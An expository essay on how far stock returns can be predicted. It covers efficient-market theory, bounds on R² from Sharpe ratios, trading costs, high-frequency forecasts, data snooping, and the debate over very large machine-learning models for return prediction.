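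The same process should make good years for shares tend to follow bad ones. In the late 1980s Fama and French estimated that past returns could predict 25% to 40% of the variation in returns over long holding periods. This evidence is weak, because sixty years of data contain only twelve separate five-year periods. According to a survey published by the Reserve Bank of Australia (2000), the evidence is fragile, and James Poterba and Lawrence Summers couldn't rule out a correlation of zero even with sixty years of data.

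The joint hypothesis problem arises here too. The survey calls it "empirically empty" to explain predictable returns by unobservable changes in risk. Eraker's equation is stricter because it requires prices to recover at the same speed as risk declines. Several measures of risk fail this test. Share prices fall when volatility jumps. Volatility soon returns to normal, but prices don't recover as the theory requires. The variance risk premium, another measure, compares the variance implied by option prices with the actual variance of returns. It predicts returns best three to five months ahead, although only 28% of a shock to it remains after one month, and less than 1% after four. Eraker's test doesn't apply to the dividend yield, because the price is part of the yield. The dividend yield therefore remains the better example of a changing risk premium, but it is harder to test.

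### Research has to pay for itself

If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering it, so nobody would gather it, and then prices couldn't reflect it. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980).

An asset will pay u = θ + ε. A trader can learn θ in advance for a cost c, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who know that θ is high buy the asset and push up its price, so the others can learn something about θ from the price without paying. They can't learn θ exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may reflect either good news or a small supply.

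More traders pay for the information until those who pay are no better off than those who don't. When the variables follow normal distributions and traders have a standard kind of risk aversion, a, this happens at

Var(u | θ) / Var(u | price) = e^(−2ac)

The left side is the uncertainty that remains for an informed trader, divided by the uncertainty for someone who sees only the price. One minus this ratio is the R² that a trader gets by paying for research:

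R² = 1 − e^(−2ac) ≈ 2ac

If an investor has a relative risk aversion of 3, a common assumption, and spends 1% of their wealth on research each year, then ac is 3 × 1% and the R² is about 6% for yearly returns. With the cost spread evenly over the year, the R² is 0.5% for monthly returns and 0.024% for daily ones. If research gave a higher R² than this, more traders would pay for it, and their trades would reveal more of θ in the price.

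More random variation in supply hides more of the information at first, but this makes research more profitable and attracts just enough new informed traders to cancel the effect. If supply doesn't vary at all, the market has no equilibrium. The price then reveals everything the informed traders know, so each of them would rather stop paying for research, but once they have all stopped, somebody can profit by starting again. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that markets settle at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

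The argument explains only predictability that costs something to find. In the model, even traders who pay nothing for information interpret the price correctly, so a pattern that anyone could see in a free price chart shouldn't survive.

Cheaper research should therefore leave less to predict. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, doubts that this will happen as language models lower the cost of reading company filings and news. He argues that cheaper research will also turn up more false patterns, and that traders who rely on similar models will make the same mistakes at the same time. Grossman and Stiglitz exclude such mistakes by assuming that traders have learned the true relation between prices and payoffs. The strength of Simonian's objection therefore depends on how prone real traders are to mistake noise for information.

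### Trading costs protect small patterns

The typical size of a predicted return is √R² times the volatility. For a $100 share with a daily volatility of 2%, a daily R² of 0.1% means the typical forecast is a move of about six cents. If it costs ten cents to buy the share and sell it again, a trader who acts on every forecast will lose money on average. The forecast move exceeds the cost on only about 11% of days. Traders with the same costs can't profit from the forecasts on the other days, so that part of the pattern can persist.

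Trading costs matter less for patterns that play out slowly. With the same R² over a month, the typical forecast is about 29 cents, but the trade still costs ten. A small R² is therefore worth more to an investor who trades rarely than to one who trades often.

*Picking a thorny rose* (2024) studies shares whose returns are predictable from the bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can immediately buy and sell. Investors who look only one step ahead lose heavily, while those who plan for later costs trade much less and do better. The Reserve Bank's survey suggests that trading costs may be why traders don't remove the small patterns in returns, but adds that this doesn't explain how the patterns arose.

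### How profitable a given R² would be

The Sharpe ratio, S, is the average excess return (the return minus the risk-free interest rate) divided by its standard deviation. For US shares it has been about 0.4 a year. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, use it to show how much a small R² is worth. They write the excess return as

r = μ + x + e

where μ is the average, x is the part that a forecaster knows in advance, and e is the surprise. Their investor weighs expected return against variance, with risk aversion γ.

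An investor who doesn't know x always holds the same proportion of their wealth in shares, μ / (γ Var(r)), and earns an average excess return of S²/γ. An investor who knows x holds (μ + x) / (γ Var(e)), which means more shares when the forecast is good and fewer when it is bad. This investor's average excess return is

(μ² + Var(x)) / (γ Var(e)) = (1/γ) × (S² + R²) / (1 − R²)

because Var(x) is R² times the variance of r, and Var(e) is the rest. The forecast therefore raises the average excess return by the proportion

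[R² / (1 − R²)] × [(1 + S²) / S²]

which is close to R²/S² over short periods.

With a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the monthly squared Sharpe ratio (S²) is 0.16/12, or 1.33%. A forecast with a monthly R² of 0.5% then raises the expected excess return by 38%, even though it leaves 99.5% of the variation in returns unexplained.

Campbell and Thompson apply this to the S&P 500, forecasting returns from the ratio of average past earnings to current prices. For monthly returns, the out-of-sample R² was 0.43%, which implies that an investor with risk aversion of 3 could raise their expected return by about 36%, or 1.7 percentage points a year. For yearly returns, the R² was 7.9% and the gain was 3.2 points a year. Part of the gain compensates the investor for taking more risk. After they adjusted for this, ruled out short selling and limited borrowing, the forecasts were commonly worth about half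 a percentage point a year before trading costs. Many other predictors of returns have failed on new data.

The formula also limits how high R² can plausibly be. On any day, an investor who knows x faces a bet whose Sharpe ratio is (μ + x) divided by the standard deviation of e. The average square of this ratio is (S² + R²) / (1 − R²). The square root of that average is the typical daily Sharpe ratio, and multiplying it by √252 gives a yearly figure, since a year has 252 trading days. The table assumes that the market's own yearly ratio is 0.4 and that trading is free.

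| Daily R² | Direction right | Implied yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 51.0% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 53.2% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 60.2% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 16 |

An investor who accepts 10% annual volatility would earn an excess return of about 16% a year from daily forecasts with an R² of 1%, and 160% with an R² of 50%. At 160% a year, $1 million grows to about $14 billion in ten years. Because the size of the bets would vary, the ratio of excess return to volatility over the whole year would be nearer 9 than 16, but that is still very high. Long before the ten years were up, the orders of the investor and anybody who copied the method would move prices and remove the pattern. For this reason nobody can keep forecasting daily share returns as accurately as meteorologists forecast tomorrow's temperature.

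Campbell and Thompson say that regressions with a large R² would be "too profitable to believe". To put a number on "large", suppose that competition removes any strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio above 1, two and a half times that of the market. With N periods in a year, the formula then gives

highest R² = (1 − 0.4²) / (N + 1)

| Horizon | Highest R² |
|---|---|
| One year | 42% |
| One month | 6.5% |
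| One week | 1.6% |
| One day | 0.33% |
| One minute | 0.0009% |
| Five seconds | 0.00007% |

The limit of 1 is a judgment, but a limit of 2 would raise the daily figure only to 1.5%. The ceiling applies to a forecast of one series. Someone who can forecast 100 shares whose movements are unrelated can spread their bets, so the ceiling for each share is about a hundredth as high.

The ceiling on predictability rises with the horizon, as the predictable part of returns does in Sims's argument about short intervals. Ferreira and Santa-Clara (2008), in *Forecasting Stock Market Returns*, predicted dividend yields, earnings growth and changes in the price–earnings ratio separately, and got an out-of-sample R² of nearly 1.6% for monthly returns and 16.7% for yearly ones. Although the yearly R² is about ten times the monthly one, both imply a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.6.

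### Variance ratios and weekly returns

If returns are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so the variance of two-week returns should be twice that of one-week returns. Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, built a test on this fact. For q weeks, the variance ratio is

VR(q) = Var(q-week return) / (q × Var(one-week return))

The variance ratio is the variance of q-week returns divided by q times the variance of one-week returns. It equals 1 for a random walk. If good weeks tend to follow good weeks, the moves accumulate and the ratio is above 1. For q = 2, it is approximately one plus the correlation between successive weekly returns. Changing volatility would make a simple version of the test reject the random walk too often, so Lo and MacKinlay adjusted their test to allow for it.

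Lo and MacKinlay used 1,216 weeks of US share returns, from September 1962 to December 1985, measured from one Wednesday to the next to avoid some of the distortions in daily prices. For an index that weighted every share equally, VR(2) was 1.30. This implies a correlation of about 0.30 between successive weeks, so one week's return could explain about 9% of the variance of the next week's. The correlation was 0.42 for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.14 for the largest fifth. When they compared four-week returns with longer ones, most of the evidence against the random walk disappeared, though not for the smallest companies.

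For the smallest companies, a correlation of 0.42 implies a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3.4 before costs, far above any plausible ceiling. For the largest companies, the same calculation gives 1.1. But earning the higher ratio would have meant trading more than 400 small companies' shares every week, which was expensive.

Out-of-date prices can also create a false correlation. If a small company's shares don't trade on Wednesday afternoon, its recorded price won't reflect that day's news until the following week. Lo and MacKinlay calculated that if 10% of shares failed to trade each day, this would produce a weekly correlation of only 0.02. Even if half failed to trade, which is unrealistic, it would be 0.17. Out-of-date prices therefore can't explain all of the 0.30.

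The returns of individual shares, by contrast, had an average correlation of −0.03 with their own returns the week before, which is statistically insignificant. An index can be predictable when its members aren't, because its return also reflects how one share's return this week relates to another's next week. An index of 500 shares has 500 relations between a share and its own past, and nearly 250,000 between a share and the past of another. Some shares' returns must therefore have helped predict the later returns of others.

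A contrarian trader bets on reversals by buying last week's losers and selling last week's winners. Profits from this strategy don't prove that investors overreact, as Lo and MacKinlay point out in *When Are Contrarian Profits Due to Stock Market Overreaction?* (1989). For example, if large companies' shares rise this week and small companies' shares follow next week, a trader who buys this week's laggards will profit without any overreaction.

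*Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) argues that returns that fail variance-ratio tests are still consistent with a martingale. This defence doesn't work against Lo and MacKinlay's version of the test, which already allows for changing volatility, so their results show that the average return itself was predictable. Lo and MacKinlay caution, based on Lucas's model, that the return investors require may have changed. That objection is better founded, but it is hard to believe that the required return on small shares changed so much from one week to the next.

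### Momentum and reversal

Over longer periods, the return on a share relative to other shares is also slightly predictable. According to the Reserve Bank's survey, shares that have recently done well tend to keep doing well for three to twelve months, a pattern economists call momentum. Part of it seems to come from the drift in prices after surprising earnings. Over one to five years the pattern reverses, and portfolios of past losers do better than the market.

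Economists disagree about the cause. *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency* (1988) presents the same two explanations that divided Shiller and Fama, fads and changes in required returns. One study in the survey found that shares with low prices relative to earnings and similar measures beat expensive ones without having more variable returns. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, though variability isn't the only kind of risk.

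### Predictability over seconds and minutes

Stock returns are far more predictable over very short horizons. In *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied 101 large US companies over the 505 trading days of 2019 and 2020. They calculated 117 predictors from recent trades and quotes, and refitted their models each day on the previous five days. The median out-of-sample R² was 10.5% for returns over the next five seconds and about 4% over the next thirty. The models predicted the direction correctly 64% of the time, and the R² was positive for every stock.

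The most useful predictors were the recent balance between buyers and sellers, the latest returns, and the balance between waiting buy and sell orders. If many traders have just been buying, more buying will probably follow for a moment. LASSO, a regression that discards weak predictors, did almost as well as more flexible models such as random forests, which average many decision trees.

If trading were free, an R² of 10.5% every five seconds would imply a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 370. But a $100 share with a volatility of 1.5% over the trading day has a volatility of about 0.022% over five seconds, so the typical forecast is a move of 0.7 cents. The smallest possible spread between the buying and selling prices is one cent, so a trader who pays the spread will usually lose money even when the forecast is right.

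The lowest-priced shares had the highest R², such as 48% for Ford, at about $8. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues explain that one cent is a large move for such a share, and that more orders wait at the best prices, which makes it easier to measure the pressure to buy or sell. Their definition of the return may also contribute. It compares the average price of the next trades with the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, so the models may partly be predicting which side of the spread the next trades will hit. A trader who pays the spread can't profit from that part of the prediction.

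The forecasts also lose accuracy quickly. For Intel, the R² fell from 14% to 2.5% if the data arrived ten milliseconds late, and returns were no longer predictable after about three minutes. This helps explain why trading firms have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on microwave towers that cut message times between New York and Chicago by about half a millisecond.

The firms best placed to profit are market makers, which offer to buy and sell at the same time and so earn the spread instead of paying it. They can use a forecast to withdraw an offer before the price moves against them. Virtu Financial, a market maker, reported in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. If its daily profits had followed a normal distribution, its yearly Sharpe ratio would have been about 50. Firms can keep such a ratio because fast equipment is expensive to build and the profit doesn't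 grow with the money invested. A fund buying $1 billion of a $50 share would need 20 million shares, but the Intel forecasts became worthless after at most 500,000 shares had changed hands. Slower investors can still use the forecasts to time trades they already plan to make.

The evidence is more mixed over periods of minutes. Sun, So and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient big data framework for validating the random walk hypothesis*, trained simple neural networks to predict the direction of ten major share indices. They found significant predictability from one price update to the next and over one and five minutes. The networks' predictions also produced meaningful cumulative returns, while large language models given only a few examples did worse. Stale prices may explain some of this predictability, because an index combines shares that last traded at slightly different moments.

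Some patterns within the trading day last longer. Aleti, Bollerslev and Siggaard (2025), in *Intraday Market Return Predictability Culled from the Factor Zoo*, predicted the market's return from earlier returns on many portfolios of shares. *Intraday momentum* reports that the market's return in the first half-hour of trading predicts its return in the last half-hour, with an out-of-sample R² of 1.2%. Betting on this once a day would give a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 before costs, which is more than competition should leave for long in such a simple pattern.

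Company news is even less useful to someone who trades at ordinary speed. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) had AI models read news about S&P 500 companies. The readings of three commercial models had a correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight change in share price, but didn't predict the change after the market opened. By the time a trader could buy at the opening price, it already included the news.

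## Why a weak signal in returns is hard to learn

The limits on R² described so far apply to a trader who already knows how to forecast. Traders first have to learn the forecast from past data, and Kelly and Xiu (2023) explain in *Financial Machine Learning* why this is harder for returns than for most things people predict with machine learning. Researchers often have only a few hundred monthly observations and can get more only by waiting. The signal is weak because competition among traders removes most of what is predictable. Markets also change, so old data can mislead, but the first two problems would exist even if markets never changed.

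### How long a weak signal takes to detect

Suppose a predictor truly explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns. To test it, a researcher runs a regression on n months of data and computes the t-statistic, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation). A worthless predictor gets a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time, so researchers usually treat 2 as the threshold for evidence.

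For a small R², the t-statistic averages about √(n × R²). Reaching 2 therefore takes

n = 4 / R² = 4 / 0.005 = 800 months

or 67 years. Even then the researcher has only an even chance of success, because the t-statistic will fall below its average about half the time. For an 80% chance, the study needs about 1,570 months, or 131 years. High-quality monthly records of US share returns begin in 1927.

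As in the earlier example of an overpriced market, more frequent data do little to shorten the wait. With the slowly varying expected return assumed earlier, detecting the signal in returns measured over v years takes 4 × (16 + v) years of data. That is about 64 years for daily or monthly returns and 68 for yearly ones.

Detecting skill by counting how often a forecast gets the direction right takes even longer. The standard error of the proportion of correct forecasts is 0.5/√n, so distinguishing 51% accuracy from coin tossing at two standard errors takes 10,000 independent forecasts, or 40 years of daily ones. An accuracy of 51% corresponds to an R² of about 0.1%, which a regression could detect with 4,000 forecasts because it also uses the size of the moves. Forecasting 500 shares a day doesn't provide 10,000 independent forecasts in a month, because most shares rise and fall together.

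### What estimation costs

A forecaster can profit from a signal without proving that it exists, but has to estimate its coefficients, and every estimate contains some noise. In an ordinary regression, each coefficient adds about 1/n of the noise variance to the expected squared error on new data. When R² is small, fitting k predictors on n observations therefore gives

expected out-of-sample R² ≈ true R² − k/n

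Estimation error in fitting ten predictors on 600 months lowers their expected out-of-sample R² by about 10/600, or 1.7 percentage points. That is more than three times the true R² of 0.5% that the table assumes the predictors have together.

| Predictors | Out-of-sample R², 600 months | Out-of-sample R², 1,200 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.25% |
| 10 | −1.2% | −0.3% |
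| 30 | −4.5% | −2.0% |

The regression with ten predictors will have an R² of about 2.2% on the 600 months used to fit it. It would need 2,000 months of data to predict new months as well as the average past return does.

Estimation error matters much less when the signal is strong. If the true R² were 80%, the same regression would lose only about 0.3 percentage points, because there is less noise to fit. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) proves a version of this for a wide class of models. The minimum estimation error, relative to the noise, depends on the predictors and the method but not on the quantity being forecast, and it grows roughly with the number of predictors per observation.

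The usual remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling the forecasts back toward the average. In the simplest case, the best fraction of each forecast to keep is

w = R² / (R² + k/n)

For ten predictors and 600 months, w is 0.23. Keeping 23% of each forecast raises the out-of-sample R² from −1.2% to about +0.12%. Ridge regression, a common method, does something similar by penalizing large coefficients.

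Nobody knows the true R², so nobody knows exactly how much to shrink. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) studies this problem for models with very many parameters. If the penalty is below a certain level, such a model can't beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. Weaker signals require larger penalties, and a forecaster who expects the signal to fade after training should shrink even more.

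### Seventeen predictors against a simple average

By the early 2000s, economists had published many variables that seemed to predict the return on the whole market, including dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. They had usually tested these relations on the same data they used to fit them. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2008) tested whether 17 such variables would have helped an investor who had only the data available at the time. They compared each variable's forecasts of the equity premium, which is the market's excess return, with the average premium up to that date.

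In the working-paper version, Welch and Goyal report that no variable would have helped such an investor beat that average, and that most would have hurt. In the published paper, they similarly conclude that the models had predicted poorly for 30 years, even on the data used to fit them, and that the coefficients seemed unstable.

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data through 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer statistically significant even on the data used for fitting, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample, which leaves at most nine or ten of the 29. The test was fairly lenient, because the data included the years in which the original researchers had found each pattern.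 In his summary of an earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, Welch called the overall performance "disappointing", though a handful of variables still did reasonably well.

A poor out-of-sample record doesn't prove that a predictor is worthless. If returns follow a normal distribution, an investor who knows the exact coefficient of a predictor with a monthly R² of 0.5% still has about a 35% chance of forecasting worse than the average return would over ten years, and 25% over thirty. *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008), an earlier version of the paper discussed above, makes the same point about genuine predictors with stable coefficients. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for the poor records of nearly all 17 variables at once, although several are closely related, such as different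 ratios of accounting figures to share prices.

Campbell and Thompson's main reply is that investors wouldn't have used the regressions so naively. In the early 1930s, for example, share prices were very low relative to earnings, which in theory predicts high returns. But the regression, estimated from a short sample, had a coefficient with the wrong sign and forecast a negative excess return. Campbell and Thompson set a coefficient to zero whenever it had the wrong sign, and the forecast to zero whenever it was negative. These rules never made the forecasts worse and almost always improved them. For yearly returns, all four valuation ratios and three interest-rate variables then had out-of-sample R² values of at least 2%.

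They got even better results by taking the coefficient from theory. In a steady state, the expected return on shares equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate of dividends, so a forecaster can use current yields and historical profitability without estimating a regression coefficient from returns. By contrast, a measure of consumption relative to wealth, which had three separately estimated components and a short history, did strikingly well on the data used for fitting but failed out of sample.

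The restrictions are common sense, but Campbell and Thompson published them after seeing the forecasts that the restrictions improve. An investor in 1930 might have chosen different ones. Still, ruling out negative expected excess returns is a mild assumption, and the theory behind valuation ratios is much older than these tests.

### Data snooping

Data snooping, or data mining, means searching the same data for many patterns and reporting the ones that look good. According to Kelly and Xiu, researchers have proposed hundreds of company characteristics as predictors of returns, and dozens of economic variables as predictors of the whole market.

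Suppose researchers test 100 variables on 800 months of data, and only five of them actually predict returns, each with an R² of 0.5%. About five of the 95 worthless variables will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Each of the five real predictors has an even chance of passing, so two or three will. If researchers publish every variable that passes, about two-thirds of the published discoveries will be false.

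Selecting the best-performing variables also makes patterns look stronger than they are. The best of 100 unrelated variables with no predictive power will typically have a t-statistic of about 2.7. Over 600 months, this corresponds to an R² of 1.2%, more than twice that of the genuine predictors.

A stricter threshold would remove most of the false discoveries, but it would also miss real ones. To keep the chance of even one false discovery among 100 tests at 5%, researchers would need a t-statistic of about 3.5. A predictor with a true R² of 0.5% would need about 2,400 months of data, or 200 years, to reach that threshold on average.

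Campbell and Thompson describe an additional bias in predicting returns from ratios that involve the share price, such as the dividend yield. A jump in price produces a high return and also lowers the yield. In any finite sample, the yield seems to return to its sample average, so high yields tend to come before falling yields and rising prices. Part of this pattern appears even if the yield doesn't predict returns.

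Testing a model on later data helps only if researchers don't also use that data to choose the model. Someone who tries twenty models on the same test years and reports the best has, in effect, fitted the model to those years.

### Machine learning on individual shares

Researchers can get far more data by forecasting thousands of shares instead of one index. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu did this in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), using about 30,000 US stocks that traded between 1957 and 2016. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?*, they combined almost 100 characteristics of the shares with economic variables to get more than 900 possible predictors.

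They compared several methods by their out-of-sample R² for monthly returns, which Mirova, an asset manager, summarizes:

| Method | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all predictors | below 0 |
| Linear models with a penalty or fewer dimensions | about 0.26% |
| Decision trees and neural networks | 0.33–0.40% |

The reference forecast was an excess return of zero. For a single share, this is harder to beat than the share's own past average, because estimating an average from five years of monthly returns lowers R² by 1/60, or 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than the true average usually explains.

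Ordinary regression fails with 900 predictors, even when fitted to millions of monthly returns, because those returns contain much less independent information than millions of unrelated observations would. Returns in the same month share the movements of the market and of whole industries, and anything that depends on the state of the economy has only one observation a month.

Most of the improvement came from shrinkage. Moving from ordinary regression to penalized linear models raised R² from negative to positive, and nonlinear methods then added only about a tenth of a percentage point. The strongest predictors were recent price trends, liquidity (how easily a share trades) and volatility. The models forecast large, liquid shares better than small ones, so out-of-date prices are unlikely to explain the result.

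As Campbell and Thompson's formula implies, even an R² this small can be valuable. Gu, Kelly and Xiu used neural-network forecasts to decide when to hold the S&P 500, and got a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for holding it all the time. A strategy that bought the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts and sold the 10% with the lowest had a ratio of 1.35. Both results are before trading costs, and the second strategy would have required a lot of trading.

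### Do very large models help?

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that a model with more parameters than observations can still be useful even if each extra predictor adds estimation error.

*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) argues for forecasting returns with very large models. Nobody knows the true relation between predictors and returns, and a model with many parameters can approximate it more closely than a simple one. Estimation error rises sharply as the number of parameters, P, approaches the number of observations, T. Once P is larger than T, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and the method chooses the set with the smallest coefficients. Adding parameters widens the choice, so the coefficients get smaller and the forecasts vary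 less. In Kelly's theory, the Sharpe ratio of a strategy that buys more shares when the forecast is higher keeps rising with model size, so he advises using "the largest P you can compute".

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou forecast the monthly return of the US stock market using data from 1926 to 2020. They started with 14 predictors from Welch and Goyal's data and the previous month's return. They turned these 15 predictors into as many as 12,000 new ones, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the originals. They trained each model on only the latest 12 months, so the largest had 1,000 parameters per observation. A strategy that traded on the forecasts had a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Its alpha, the part of its average return that its exposure to the market can't explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9.

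Detecting a weak signal should take decades of data, so success with only 12 months was surprising. *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reports that at least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that when the model has more parameters than its 12 training months (P > T), its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in those months, with larger weights on months in which the predictors resembled today's. Most of these predictors change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the latest ones. The forecast therefore tends to follow the market's recent direction, which makes the strategy a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months look less similar to today, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

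Nagel imitated this with a one-line rule. It averages the past 12 monthly returns, with weights that decline steadily from the latest month to the oldest, and divides by the recent variance of the predictors. The rule's alpha had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the large model in his version of the test. After he controlled for the rule's returns, about two-thirds of the large model's alpha disappeared, and the rest was statistically insignificant.

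To test whether the model would respond to a change in the data, he then added an artificial component to the market's returns, so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from returns should have switched from momentum to betting on reversals, but this one kept following momentum and lost money. In real data, almost all of the strategy's gains came before the 1970s.

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's regression had no intercept, the constant term that lets a regression predict the average return when its predictors are uninformative. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) added one in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, and the forecasts of the 12,000-feature model came close to the average return of the past 12 months. The table shows yearly Sharpe ratios for three strategies. The large model uses the penalty for which Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had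 reported the highest Sharpe ratio.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Bet on the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Bet on the 12,000-feature model | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The returns of the last two strategies had a correlation of 0.97 over the whole period, and the large model's out-of-sample R² against the 12-month average was approximately zero. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty using only past data, as a real investor would have to, they ended up with the largest available penalty in 48% of months, which reduced the model to a plain average. In another test, they replaced the features with blocks from randomly chosen periods, which destroyed any link with later returns. The model's Sharpe ratio with the real features was lower than about two-thirds of those with the scrambled features.

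Their theory also explains why large models can seem to learn when there is nothing to learn. When the predictors are worthless and the model is fitted without a penalty, the extra error in a standard case is the noise variance divided by (P/T − 1). That is ten times the noise variance at P/T = 1.1 and about a thousandth of it at P/T = 1,000. The error falls as the model grows because the model's forecasts approach the average.

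In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud answer that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or results. One critic, Buncic, had found that simple models did better with an intercept and a different way of averaging the results. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of seminar slides from Seoul National University, summarizes Kelly and Malamud's reply, which is that they left out the intercept to stop the model from merely learning momentum, and that averaging many simple models in effect produces a complex one.

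The second point is reasonable, but it makes "complexity" hard to define, since a model with 12,000 parameters and a heavy penalty can behave like one with two or three. The first point is weaker, because Nagel found momentum in the model without an intercept. Guo and colleagues found that this model's apparent skill came from predictors that didn't average zero and so partly substituted for the missing intercept.

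Chen, Kelly and Malamud have since shifted the argument from what large models can predict to what they miss. Let L be the estimation error, relative to the noise, that a model should make on a given set of predictors. A model with nothing to learn should then have an out-of-sample R² of about −L. If it does better than that, it must have found some signal, and the true R² is at least

(out-of-sample R² + L) / (1 + L)

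For example, if L is 0.30 and the model's measured R² is −4%, the true R² is at least 20%. Chen and colleagues report a lower bound of 20% for US market returns, although their measured R² was negative. In slides from May 2026, they conclude that a firm may be wrong to reject an expensive dataset just because a few models found nothing in it.

Investors who could use a monthly R² of 20% would earn a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.8, and competition should remove such an opportunity. But competition can't remove a pattern that nobody can learn, so the claim could still be true. The bound of 20% is uncertain, though, because the calculation assumes that the noise in returns is independent of the predictors and has the same distribution at all times, while real returns have calm and turbulent periods. Even if the bound is right, a forecaster can't use most of that predictability with the available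 data.

The evidence against very large models is strongest for forecasts of the whole market from a year of data. Even there, *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) reports that adding parameters helps up to about 50 per observation, which would be 600 features instead of 12,000. Large models may do better on individual shares, where Nagel accepts that comparing thousands of companies gives a model more to learn from in a short period. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) suggests a compromise in which a model generates many candidate factors and keeps only a few. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) reports that when markets are most volatile, a simple model trained on recent data can beat a complex one trained on the full history.

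## Why patterns in returns weaken once traders use them

Patterns in returns change, partly because traders act on them. A model trained on recent data can therefore beat one trained on the full history.

### From discovery to decay

Suppose that for fifty years the shares of certain small companies have risen by 1% more than the market, on average, in the first week of January. A researcher publishes this pattern. The next year, traders buy these shares in the last week of December, and their buying raises the price by 0.6% before January begins, leaving a rise of only 0.4% for January. The year after that, other traders buy in mid-December to get ahead of them, and the rise moves earlier still.

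A model fitted to the fifty years of returns forecasts no unusual rise in December and an unusual 1% rise in January, and both forecasts are wrong. Refitting the model every year helps only slowly, because one new January has little effect on an estimate based on fifty old ones.

The damage to the forecast is easy to calculate. Let x be the old model's forecast, measured from the average return, and f the fraction of the pattern that remains, so that the return is now f·x plus noise. Apart from the noise, the squared error is f²x² for someone who ignores the pattern and (1−f)²x² for someone who uses the old model. The difference is (2f−1)x², so

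new out-of-sample R² ≈ (2f − 1) × old R²

If three-quarters of the pattern remains, the old model's R² halves. If half remains, the model is no better than forecasting the average return, and if less remains, it is worse. A trader who follows the old model will bet too much but can still make money before costs, because its forecasts have the right direction.

Using only recent data avoids this problem but increases estimation error. A pattern must be unusually strong to be worth learning from a few years of returns, and strong patterns attract traders soonest.

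### Efficient relative to which models?

In *Efficient market hypothesis and forecasting* (2004), Timmermann and Granger expect stable patterns to "self-destruct" once many investors discover them, and they make this process part of the definition of an efficient market. *Chasing Trends down Wall Street* (Kahra, Schadewitz and Blevins, 2005) gives the definition in detail. A market is efficient "locally in time" if no forecasting model available at that time, fitted to the data then available, can be expected to earn a profit after adjusting for risk and trading costs.

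The set of available models grows as people invent new ones. A neural network that would have made money on 1975 share prices doesn't show that the market was inefficient then, because nobody could have trained it at the time. Under the definition, the inventor of a new method can also earn a "honeymoon" of profits before the method spreads.

A test of market efficiency has to specify five things: the models that existed at each date, how investors chose among them, the information they had, the proper reward for risk, and the costs and limits of trading. The need to specify the reward for risk is known as the joint hypothesis problem. The first two items make the efficient market hypothesis even harder to refute, because its defenders can respond to any profitable rule found in old data by saying that nobody knew it at the time. That response is convincing for neural networks but weak for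 simple rules that traders could have worked out on paper.

Kahra and colleagues tried a trend-following rule on daily values of the S&P 500 index from 1940 to 2005. It beat holding the index from the early 1960s until about 1980, and then stopped working. They suggest that the pattern had become widely known or that the market had changed in a way their model couldn't handle, but results from one rule aren't enough to tell which.

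Timmermann (2008), in *Elusive return predictability*, found that a range of models forecast US stock returns rather poorly most of the time, with short periods of modest success. Investors are more likely to adopt a method that has worked recently, so a forecaster who switches to one may do so at the same time as many others.

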